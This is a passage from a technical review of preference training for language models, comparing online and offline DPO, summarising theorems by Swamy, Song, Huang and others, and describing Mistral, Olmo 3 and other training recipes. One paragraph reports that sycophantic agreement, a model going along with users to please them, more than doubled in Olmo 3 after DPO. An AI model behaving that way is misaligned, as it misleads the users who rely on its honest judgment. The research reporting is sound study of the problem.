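Llama-3 always gained more from training on its own responses than on the dataset, about three times as much in the first round. Phi-2 always did better with the dataset, though its scores barely changed. Zephyr gained more from the dataset at first, but far more from its own responses after that. Its best result, 33.3%, came from training on the dataset and then on its own responses, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses.

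Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely produces good responses, so it benefits from diverse examples that show what the judge values. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it benefits more from high-quality responses. The survey by Zhao and colleagues makes a similar but more general distinction between outside data, which can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce, and the model's own samples, which help correct the behaviour it already has.

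To test the role of diversity, Sun's team trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were of higher quality than the dataset's but less diverse. Llama-3's responses raised the untrained Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the dataset. But after a first round of training on the dataset, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, while more of the dataset added 3.0. Quality alone can't explain why the dataset helped more at first. Diversity is a plausible reason, but the two sets may differ in other ways, such as the size of the quality gap within each pair.

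Zephyr's own responses produced an even larger gain in the second round, of 12.5 points. Their advantage over Llama-3's responses depends on the correction for length. Without it, both kinds of data led to a win rate of about 37%.

### A test for choosing the data

Sun and colleagues propose a simple way to tell which stage a model has reached:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the model and two from the dataset.
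2. Ask the preference model to compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons.
3. Count the wins over all prompts. If the model's responses win more than half, train on them. Otherwise, use the dataset.

The theory behind the test imagines an ideal distribution of text, π_G, in which a response's probability reflects the judge's preferences:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(log π_G(y₁ | x) − log π_G(y₂ | x)).

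The better data source is the one whose probabilities rank responses more like π_G's do. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. A source then agrees with the judge exactly when its own response wins, so the measure of agreement becomes a win rate. The theory is only a rough guide, because two distributions can rank every response identically and still give them very different probabilities.

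Before training on the dataset, Llama-3's own responses won 62% of comparisons against the dataset's, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. (The paper defines this score in words as the dataset's share of wins, but its algorithm and conclusions match the model's share.) After training on the dataset, Zephyr's score rose to 66%, which correctly predicted that it would benefit more from its own responses.

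Across five models trained with DPO, the test picked the better data source in 14 of 15 cases. This record is less impressive than it sounds because nine of the cases involve Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, for which the dataset was always better and the final win rates stayed below 10%. In four of those nine, the two sources differed by less than a point.

The test was wrong once, for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons with those in the dataset, but training on them raised its win rate by only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the dataset. Sun's team attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons in a separate evaluation that controlled for length. The test's result evidently depends on how one measures quality.

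The test failed more seriously with SLiC, another preference loss. After Llama-3 had trained on the dataset, its own responses were the better choice according to the test, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Comparing response quality can help choose the data, but it cannot guarantee stable training.

### Another model's responses across languages

*CroCo* tested how much of its multilingual improvement depended on the model learning from its own responses. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven European languages. A reward model scored them, and each preference pair combined the best response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. The researchers then trained EuroLLM again on responses from a different model, aya-3B.

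Training EuroLLM on all seven languages at once raised its average score by about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with aya's. Its own responses did better in German, English, Spanish, French and Dutch, and aya's did better in Danish and Italian. Training on Italian alone produced a much larger difference, with a gain of 3.6 points from EuroLLM's own responses and a loss of 0.5 from aya's.

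The researchers conclude that the source of the responses matters more than their quality. The experiment can't separate source from quality, because aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size and may have written worse responses. In the main experiments, aya-3B also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. A lower temperature makes the responses more alike, which leaves less contrast for DPO to learn from.

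### Offline and online DPO in published recipes

Model developers have recently used both approaches. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral AI's models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained with online DPO. For each fresh pair of responses, a separate model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss weights both possible outcomes by these probabilities instead of treating one response as the certain winner.

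Mistral's researchers say that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO, but they give no scores for the offline version. They found the online version particularly useful against responses that never end, which the training procedure automatically counts as losers. Online sampling exposes this fault whenever the current model produces it, while an offline dataset can discourage it only if the dataset contains examples.

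Mistral trains its reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO before online DPO, which is meant to improve their conversation, since this often lags behind their problem-solving. Online DPO substantially raised the chat scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The smallest model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

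The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for a 123-billion-parameter model built for Singapore's public safety agencies. Its developers chose online DPO to avoid a mismatch between the training responses and the model's own. They combined fresh pairs with existing responses that people had ranked. After this stage, 3.8% of the model's responses still failed to end, but the developers do not give the rate before it. Mistral staff also worked on this model, so the report isn't independent support for Mistral's approach.

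The Allen Institute for AI chose fixed preference pairs for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of fully open models. Its reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The developers kept the DPO stage partly because reinforcement learning produced larger gains after it than directly after fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2% to 70.7% and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 75.8% to 81.9%. It slightly lowered scores on two tests of following precise instructions, but reinforcement learning then raised them above their pre-DPO level.

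*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down Olmo 3's preference data. About half of the 260,000 pairs use "delta learning", which takes a stronger model's response as the winner and a weaker model's as the loser, without a judge. Qwen3-32B wrote the winners and Qwen3-0.6B the losers. A GPT model judged most of the remaining pairs.

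The mix of generators in a preference dataset may matter. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests two small models, comparing a mixed preference dataset with pairs that all come from one combination of generators. Pairs from the same two Qwen3 models raised the small models' average benchmark scores by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, while the mixed dataset raised them by 3.2 and 3.8.

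Training on another model's responses can also introduce unwanted behaviour. Sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user's view to please them, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone than after training on the delta pairs alone.

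## Same data, same optimiser: the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues

In Tang's experiment, the online learner did better without receiving any new human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that online and offline training should produce the same policy under idealised conditions. They then compared the two methods again, keeping as much as possible the same for both, and used the results to test six explanations for the online advantage.

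### Why sampling adds no information

The argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If someone computes Z from Y alone, Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Here X is the judges' true preferences, Y is the labelled dataset and Z is a reward model trained on it. Training may therefore lose information about those preferences, but it cannot add any.

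Sampling from the policy doesn't add information about the judges' preferences either. The responses depend on the policy's weights and on random numbers unrelated to the judges. The reward model labels these responses using only what it learned from the old pairs. The starting model has knowledge of its own, but both learners begin with it.

Given a reward model and unlimited computing power, an online learner could calculate the optimal policy without any samples, by working backwards from every complete response. But the inequality limits only how much information is available, not how easily a learner can use it.

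### The equivalence theorems

Swamy and colleagues prove two theorems about RLHF, both assuming that the reward models and the policies represent the same set of reward functions. In the first, the RLHF objective rewards randomness instead of using a reference policy, and RLHF gives the same result as maximum likelihood, which directly picks the policy whose log-probabilities best explain the labels. In the second, the objective includes the reference policy, and RLHF gives the same result as DPO.

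The paper sets β = 1, but the idea of the proof works for any β:

1. RLHF fits a reward r̂ to the preference pairs by the same logistic regression that DPO uses to fit β log(π/π_ref). If both search the same functions, they find the same best fit, so r̂(x, y) = β log[π_DPO(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + c(x), where c(x) is a constant that comparisons cannot detect.
2. RLHF next maximises E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Substituting the expression for r̂ turns this into c(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_DPO), as in the earlier derivation, so RLHF ends at the DPO policy.

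The same steps give the result for maximum likelihood when the reference policy is uniform. The proof does not depend on the dataset's size or coverage, so the equivalence holds even for a small, unrepresentative one. If several functions fit the data equally well, RLHF and DPO share the same set of solutions but may reach different ones.

### The summarisation experiment

Swamy and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, and tl;dr, a public dataset of forum posts with short summaries. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then trained the offline learner with DPO on about 93,000 human-labelled pairs.

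For the online learner, the team trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model with a new output layer. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the team paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. They then trained the policy on these new preference pairs with the same DPO loss, β (0.05) and number of steps.

GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, gives these average win rates over three training runs:

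| Training | Pythia-1.4B (%) | Pythia-2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Starting from the same model, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. More training does not explain the difference, since a second offline pass added only 2.5 points. The gain also does not seem to come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, because a round of online DPO after offline DPO improved a second score as well. That score measured how well a policy fit the human labels, with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference.

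The online and offline learners differed in more than how fresh their data was. They trained on responses from different models, and the online learner's pairs had a strong contrast because each combined the best and worst of 25 responses. The team also sampled the online learner's responses only once, before training, so the Meta researchers would call its run offline.

The labels also differed. The reward model always ranks a given pair the same way, and with unanimous labels DPO can widen the reward gap well beyond the one the reward model assigned. The online learner's target was therefore not exactly the policy described in the theorem. In the run that followed offline DPO, the team also reset the reference to the offline policy, which weakened the overall KL penalty.

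### Five explanations that fall short

Tang's team had concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not identify a mechanism, because the reward model's labels contain no new information. They do not test this explanation separately, and their objection does not rule out that the samples make existing information easier to use.

Regularisation might also explain the gap between online and offline methods. Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO controls the KL divergence only when its data cover the responses the policy might produce. Swamy's team reply that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap, and that SimPO, a preference loss with no reference policy, performs well. They also point out that both of their learners used the same regulariser, but this argument is weak because, on Song's account, the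 same loss regularises better when the pairs come from the policy itself.

Online samples might also make optimisation easier, even if they are redundant. Filling in some squares of a Sudoku adds no information if the clues already determine the answer, but it makes the puzzle faster to solve. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Further redundant samples evidently add little, although the original batch may have made optimisation easier.

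A fourth possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset, with two summaries per post from the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o as the labeller. The 1.4B model reached 56.8% with offline DPO, 58.8% with online DPO from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% with online DPO after offline DPO. The last run's large gain, despite the narrower data, counts against this explanation.

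However, the gap between the two runs that started from the fine-tuned model shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy's team expected this, since both learners were now training on summaries from the same model. The smaller gap also suggests that much of the original gap was due to the source of the offline responses, as one would expect from Tang's results on data close to the starting policy. GPT-4o was both labeller and judge here, which may also have helped the offline learner.

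The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar responses. To test it, the team measured the probability that each model assigned to human labels on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Model used to predict the label | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy trained without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
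| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

Models that predicted the labels better also picked better summaries from a batch of 25. This result fits the explanation, but Swamy's team consider the explanation incomplete because the separate reward model already did better on familiar data. Some of the reward model's lead may come from its learning rate, which was ten times higher than the policies'.

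### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, based on the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. They call this difference a generation-verification gap, and computer scientists widely believe that many problems have one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction in every square.

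This alone does not explain the online advantage. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, a standard argument based on counting those functions implies that both need the same amount of data. The explanation therefore also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the networks are large enough to represent both. Many experiments support this assumption, though researchers disagree about why it holds.

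On this account, training the reward model finds a simple reward that fits the labels, and the second stage of online training finds the best policy for that reward, so the procedure considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the same labels but are not optimal for any simple reward. A third theorem shows that maximum likelihood would match RLHF if it searched only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided that the policy class contains all of them. Swamy's team know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model first.

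DPO learns a reward too, but in a less convenient form. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, so the optimal policy needs a value for every unfinished response:

Q(x, prefix) = β log E[exp(η r(x, y))],

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference policy might complete the prefix. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(ηQ) and rescales.

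Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, with η = 2. The reference policy finishes correctly 50% of the time if it opens with method A and 5% of the time if it opens with method B. Then exp(ηQ) is 4.19 for A and 1.32 for B, so the optimal policy should raise the odds of opening with A rather than B by a factor of about 3.2. The reward model only has to learn to tell correct final answers from wrong ones, while the policy also has to learn how often the reference policy succeeds with each method.

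To test whether summaries are easier to judge than to write, the team varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries from a batch almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not clearly better. Larger policies did write better summaries. These results are consistent with the reward function being simple, although a shortage of preference data could also explain why larger reward models did not clearly improve.

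### Tasks on which the gap is small

If online training helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one, its advantage should disappear when the two are equally hard. In one test, the 1.4B model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning ahead. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. That gain of 1.3 points compares with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

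Another test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in the same order, in a particular human-written summary that the model cannot see. Predicting the score exactly would require knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further round of online DPO lowered this to 0.352. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

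Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers the short ones better. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to provide useful labels.

The hypothesis also implies that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited data, which would fully determine the policy even without a reward model. But when the team trained on different fractions of the preference data, the gap stayed at roughly 10–12 points. (This figure comes from the earlier version of the paper and is larger than the 6 points in the later one.) They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. They may be right, but then the experiment could not have counted against the hypothesis, whatever the result.

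### When the model classes are too limited

Even with unlimited data, RLHF and DPO may not be equivalent if the models are misspecified, meaning that the reward models cannot represent the true reward or the policy class does not contain the optimal policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method performs better in each case, as measured by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

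| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | RLHF and DPO both find the optimal policy | DPO finds the optimal policy; RLHF can do worse |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | RLHF finds the best available policy; offline and online DPO can do worse | Either can win; if the classes match, RLHF and DPO tie and online DPO can beat both |

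The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows how DPO can go wrong when the policy class is limited. Suppose the only available policies are the reference policy and a "bold" policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.79. The bold policy treats C as if its reward were 2 instead of 1. Under the true reward, the reference policy scores 0.25 and the bold policy 0.17, so RLHF with the correct reward keeps the reference policy.

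Offline DPO selects the bold policy. When the reference policy generates the pairs, two-thirds of the pairs whose responses differ compare A with B, and the bold policy predicts these comparisons perfectly. Its mistakes about C hardly affect the loss, even though the policy would produce C 79% of the time.

Fresh samples reveal the mistake but don't solve the problem. If the bold policy generates the pairs, 94% of the useful ones involve C, and DPO switches to the reference policy. New pairs from the reference policy then make the bold policy look better again, so online DPO alternates between the two. If the reward class is limited in the same way, the reward model also scores C too highly, and RLHF selects the same policy as offline DPO.

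Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also won when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

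Swamy and colleagues also support the generation-verification explanation with a theorem about limited data. In their example, the reward for a two-token response depends on only k of d features, but the matching DPO policy depends on all d. With n comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of order k log d/n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If d = 1,000 and k = 50, the numerators are about 345 for the reward model and 1,000 for DPO.

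The result is limited because the faster rate requires a method that is hard to compute, and the practical alternative guarantees only √(k log d/n). DPO's lower bound applies once n is at least of order d², and for such n the practical guarantee is no better than d/n. However, in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models learned preferences more efficiently than DPO.

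Shi's team cite the ROUGE-L result as a case where the policy class is too limited for online DPO to help much, whereas Swamy's team attribute it to a reward that is as complicated as the policy. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### When the labels are new

The information argument no longer applies if people or a stronger model label the fresh pairs, since each label can then add information. Shi's version of online DPO labels fresh pairs according to the true preferences. The new labels correct errors on the responses that the current policy produces, which helps explain how this version can beat RLHF and offline DPO when both classes are limited.

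That mechanism can't explain the results of Swamy and colleagues. If a reward model from the matching class labels the fresh pairs according to its own preference probabilities, the offline DPO policy already predicts those labels as well as possible on every pair, so training on them can't improve its predictions.

The generation-verification explanation has the opposite limitation. It depends on a learned reward model to narrow the search, and there isn't one when people or a stronger model label the pairs directly. DPO then has to learn the policy from the labels, just as it does offline.

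The Meta experiments make this limitation clearer. Meta's offline run on chat prompts resembled Swamy's online run, since a reward model labelled samples from the starting policy. Replacing the samples as the policy changed still brought a large gain. Both of Meta's runs used the same reward model, so a simple reward model cannot explain that gain by itself.

Swamy's team could reply that the learner needs later batches of pairs, as well as the first, to find the best policy for the reward model. But then fresh samples would help the learner use information it already has, and the online advantage would not come only from the simplicity of the reward.

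## What a fixed dataset fails to cover: the separation result of Song and colleagues

Fresh samples are useful even without labels. The KL penalty is an average over the responses the current policy writes, so estimating it directly requires samples from that policy. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue that offline DPO can fail to control this penalty on responses missing from its dataset. They prove that DPO therefore needs better data than online RLHF, even though the RLHF learner they study gets no new human judgments.

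### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy generates the offline pairs. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a finite number C_glo such that

π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every prompt, every response and every policy π that the learner might consider. If the learner may choose any policy at all, one of its options is to give y every time. The condition then means that the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²³⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens, so C_glo would have to be at least that large.

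Local coverage requires the same kind of bound only for policies near the reference policy:

π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_ε whenever KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε.

C_ε cannot exceed C_glo. They differ most when the reference policy gives some response a probability of zero. C_glo is then infinite, but any policy that uses the response also has an infinite KL divergence, so the local condition excludes that policy.

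### A perfect fit with an unbounded penalty

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a good one with reward 1, a poor one with reward 0, and gibberish, also with reward 0. The reference policy writes the good and poor responses with equal probability and never writes the gibberish, so the offline dataset contains only comparisons between the good response and the poor one. Even unlimited labels determine only the ratio of the trained policy's probability of writing the good response to its probability of writing the poor one. At η = 2, this ratio should be e², or about 7.4.

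| Response | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Another policy that fits perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.088 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.012 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

The last two policies predict every label equally well, so both minimise the DPO loss. But one produces gibberish 90% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. If the reference policy assigned the gibberish a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 12. This policy would then score about −6 on the KL-regularised objective, compared with 0.72 for the optimal policy. The divergence grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

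In their proof, Song and colleagues require DPO's log-ratios to predict the rewards themselves, not only the differences between them, with a small average squared error on the reference policy's responses. Even under this stricter requirement, a policy with an error of e can multiply the probability of every covered response by exp(−√e/β) and give the remaining probability to an uncovered one. At β = 0.1, a policy with an error of 0.01 can move 63% of the probability this way. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

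These theorems show that bad solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. If each response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's by the same amount and leave the gibberish's score unchanged. Training from the reference policy would then never reach the bad solution in the example. But a language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so changing the probabilities of two responses changes those of others too. Tang's team found that the probability of the winning responses fell most in offline training, which is the first half of this failure.

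### How online samples bound the divergence

Under the learned reward, the RLHF solution must score at least as well on the KL-regularised objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. If the learned rewards all lie between −R and R, no policy can gain more than 2R in reward. Therefore

KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

The RLHF policy always stays within this distance of the reference policy, so local coverage is enough for a guarantee. If the learned reward has average squared error e on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is at most of order C_ε√e, with ε = 2R/β. DPO's guarantee has C_glo in place of C_ε. In both guarantees, the coefficient measures how much larger the error may be on the responses the new policy favours.

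The argument depends on the limit R on rewards. If a reward model gave gibberish an infinite reward, RLHF would train the policy to write nothing else. Developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no natural limit. The result doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues, because that theorem assumes that the reward models and policies represent the same functions. The assumption fails here because the bad policy in the example implies an infinite reward for gibberish, which no bounded reward model can represent.

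The numerical improvement may be small in practice. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound on the divergence is 20. A policy that always gives one response has a divergence of 20 if the reference policy gives that response with probability e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million. Many of a language model's possible responses are about that rare, so C_ε would be at least about 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can still allow exponentially large errors. They show that local coverage is sufficient for online methods, but not that it is necessary.

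### HyPO: offline labels and an online penalty

If offline DPO fails because nothing limits its KL divergence, the simplest remedy is to add an explicit penalty. Song and colleagues call the resulting method hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It minimises

L_DPO(π) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of offline preference pairs and compute the DPO loss.
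2. Sample a response to each prompt from the current policy. Nobody labels these responses, and there is no reward model.
3. Use log(π/π_ref) on the new samples to estimate how the KL divergence changes with the model's weights, then update the weights to reduce both terms.

In the example where the reference policy gives gibberish a tiny probability, a policy that had drifted towards gibberish would soon sample it. The log-ratio would then be very large, and the penalty would push the probability of gibberish down. Samples from the reference policy would almost never include gibberish, so the problem would go undetected in them.

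The team compared HyPO with DPO on the tl;dr summarisation task using Pythia models, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. They report the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the average score out of 10 on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark.

| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, win rate (%) | 42.2 | 46.4 |
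| Pythia-1.4B, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, win rate (%) | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

HyPO raised the summarisation win rates by about 4 and 6 points. On MT-Bench, where the starting model scored 8.10, HyPO avoided the drop that DPO caused. Since HyPO's fresh samples are unlabelled, any benefit from them must come from regularisation. However, HyPO adds a second penalty to the one already in the DPO loss, so some of the gain may come from stronger regularisation overall, which a larger β might also provide.

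HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online methods, and suggest that a learned reward function may also generalise better. Swamy's later experiments tested that possibility.

### When the KL penalty is too weak

An online penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, but it can't correct a mistaken reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation offline, even when training finds the best policy for the learned reward. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal KL-regularised policy can multiply a response's reference probability by up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a rare response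 with an overestimated reward can become common.

One of their examples shows the problem. Suppose the learner has 1,000 pairs from the reference policy and must choose between two reward functions. They agree about two common responses but disagree about which of two rare responses is excellent and which is worthless. The dataset has a 13.5% chance of containing neither rare response, in which case both reward functions fit equally well and the learner may choose the wrong one. At β = 0.05 the results are:

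| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO probability | χPO probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Decoy | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0% | under 0.1% |

DPO earns an average reward of about 0.02, although the dataset contains plenty of evidence for a response worth 0.5. RLHF with the same learned reward would reach the same policy, even if it measured the KL penalty accurately on fresh samples. Unlabelled samples can fix the problem in the gibberish example but not in this one. A larger β would help here, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which DPO fails at every β.

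### χPO and pessimism

The last column comes from χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), Huang and colleagues' proposed alternative. It follows the principle of pessimism, which means judging a policy by the lowest value the data plausibly support. A response whose reward is uncertain therefore needs a much higher estimated reward before the policy favours it.

To apply the principle, a learner needs a measure of how unreliable its reward estimate becomes as the policy moves away from the data. The average probability ratio,

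C(π) = E[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for responses drawn from π,

provides one. Let e be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error on responses from π is at most √(C(π) · e). Up to a constant, C(π) is the χ² divergence from the reference policy, so penalising this divergence also penalises the possible error in the reward.

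To put the penalty into DPO, Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm of each probability ratio z with

φ(z) = z + log z,

and clip the resulting reward gap so that extreme values do not dominate. Under the KL penalty alone, the optimal ratio grows exponentially with the reward. Under χPO it grows only about linearly, up to a maximum of roughly 1 + R/β, which is 11 instead of 22,000 at R = 1 and β = 0.1. The log term keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

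With a suitable β and n pairs, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any chosen policy π by at most about

V · exp(2R) · √(C(π) · log M/n),

where M is the number of policies in the class and V is a limit on the implied reward gaps. Only the coverage of the policy used for comparison matters, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Without it, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee in general.

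They tested χPO against DPO on tl;dr with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO mainly made training more robust. With a weak penalty or long training, DPO collapsed while χPO kept most of its performance. At DPO's usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two were practically tied. χPO also over-optimised eventually, losing about 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

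### When the source of the data is unknown

χPO's theory assumes that the reference policy generated the pairs, because the penalty depends on how often each response could have appeared in the dataset. Public datasets such as UltraFeedback contain responses from many models, including proprietary ones whose probabilities are unavailable. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, address this case with a method they call PEPO.

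PEPO splits the preference data into several parts and trains a separate policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value any trained policy assigns it, after a correction that puts the values on the same scale. A response can therefore become common only if all the policies assign it a high value. In the decoy example, this should help if the policies assign different values to the rare responses.

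On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose for a few passes and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off when the ensemble was large enough. At each method's best point, PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added imitation loss. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

The theory behind PEPO covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, a much narrower setting than the experiments. Its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can achieve the same guarantee for general policy classes. PEPO also needs several models to generate each response and doesn't produce a single set of weights for further training.

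In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use held-out preference labels to estimate a range of plausible reward gaps, then train the policy against the worst case in that range. Their guarantee covers the KL-regularised objective, but they prove that the ranges can introduce a bias that more unlabelled data will not remove. With Qwen3-8B, the method's accuracy on preference pairs was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average, meaning the model was slightly more certain about preferences.

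### How much of the online advantage remains

Offline training can sometimes work despite missing responses. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can correctly favour a response absent from its training data if the model represents responses by suitable features. Suppose three responses lie evenly along a line in feature space, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The dataset compares only the first two. If rewards are linear in the features, the gap between their rewards also determines the third response's reward. At η = 2, the optimal probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so both responses in the dataset become less likely, as they should. If the third response were actually gibberish, the same extrapolation would wrongly make it the most likely response.

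Better-matched data can also remove much of the online advantage, as it did when Swamy's offline pairs came from the fine-tuned model. But Meta's offline learner had such data too and still did far worse than online training on chat, so good coverage at the start of training is evidently not always enough.

The evidence on changed losses is less direct, because neither Huang nor Barla includes an online learner in the main comparisons. At the standard setting on tl;dr, χPO gained 0.7 points over DPO, while Swamy's online learner gained about 6 points on the same task with slightly larger models. The set-ups differ, but there is little sign that preventing over-optimisation alone would close the gap in peak performance. The case for χPO and PEPO is strongest when fresh labels are unavailable or developers cannot reliably stop training at the best point.

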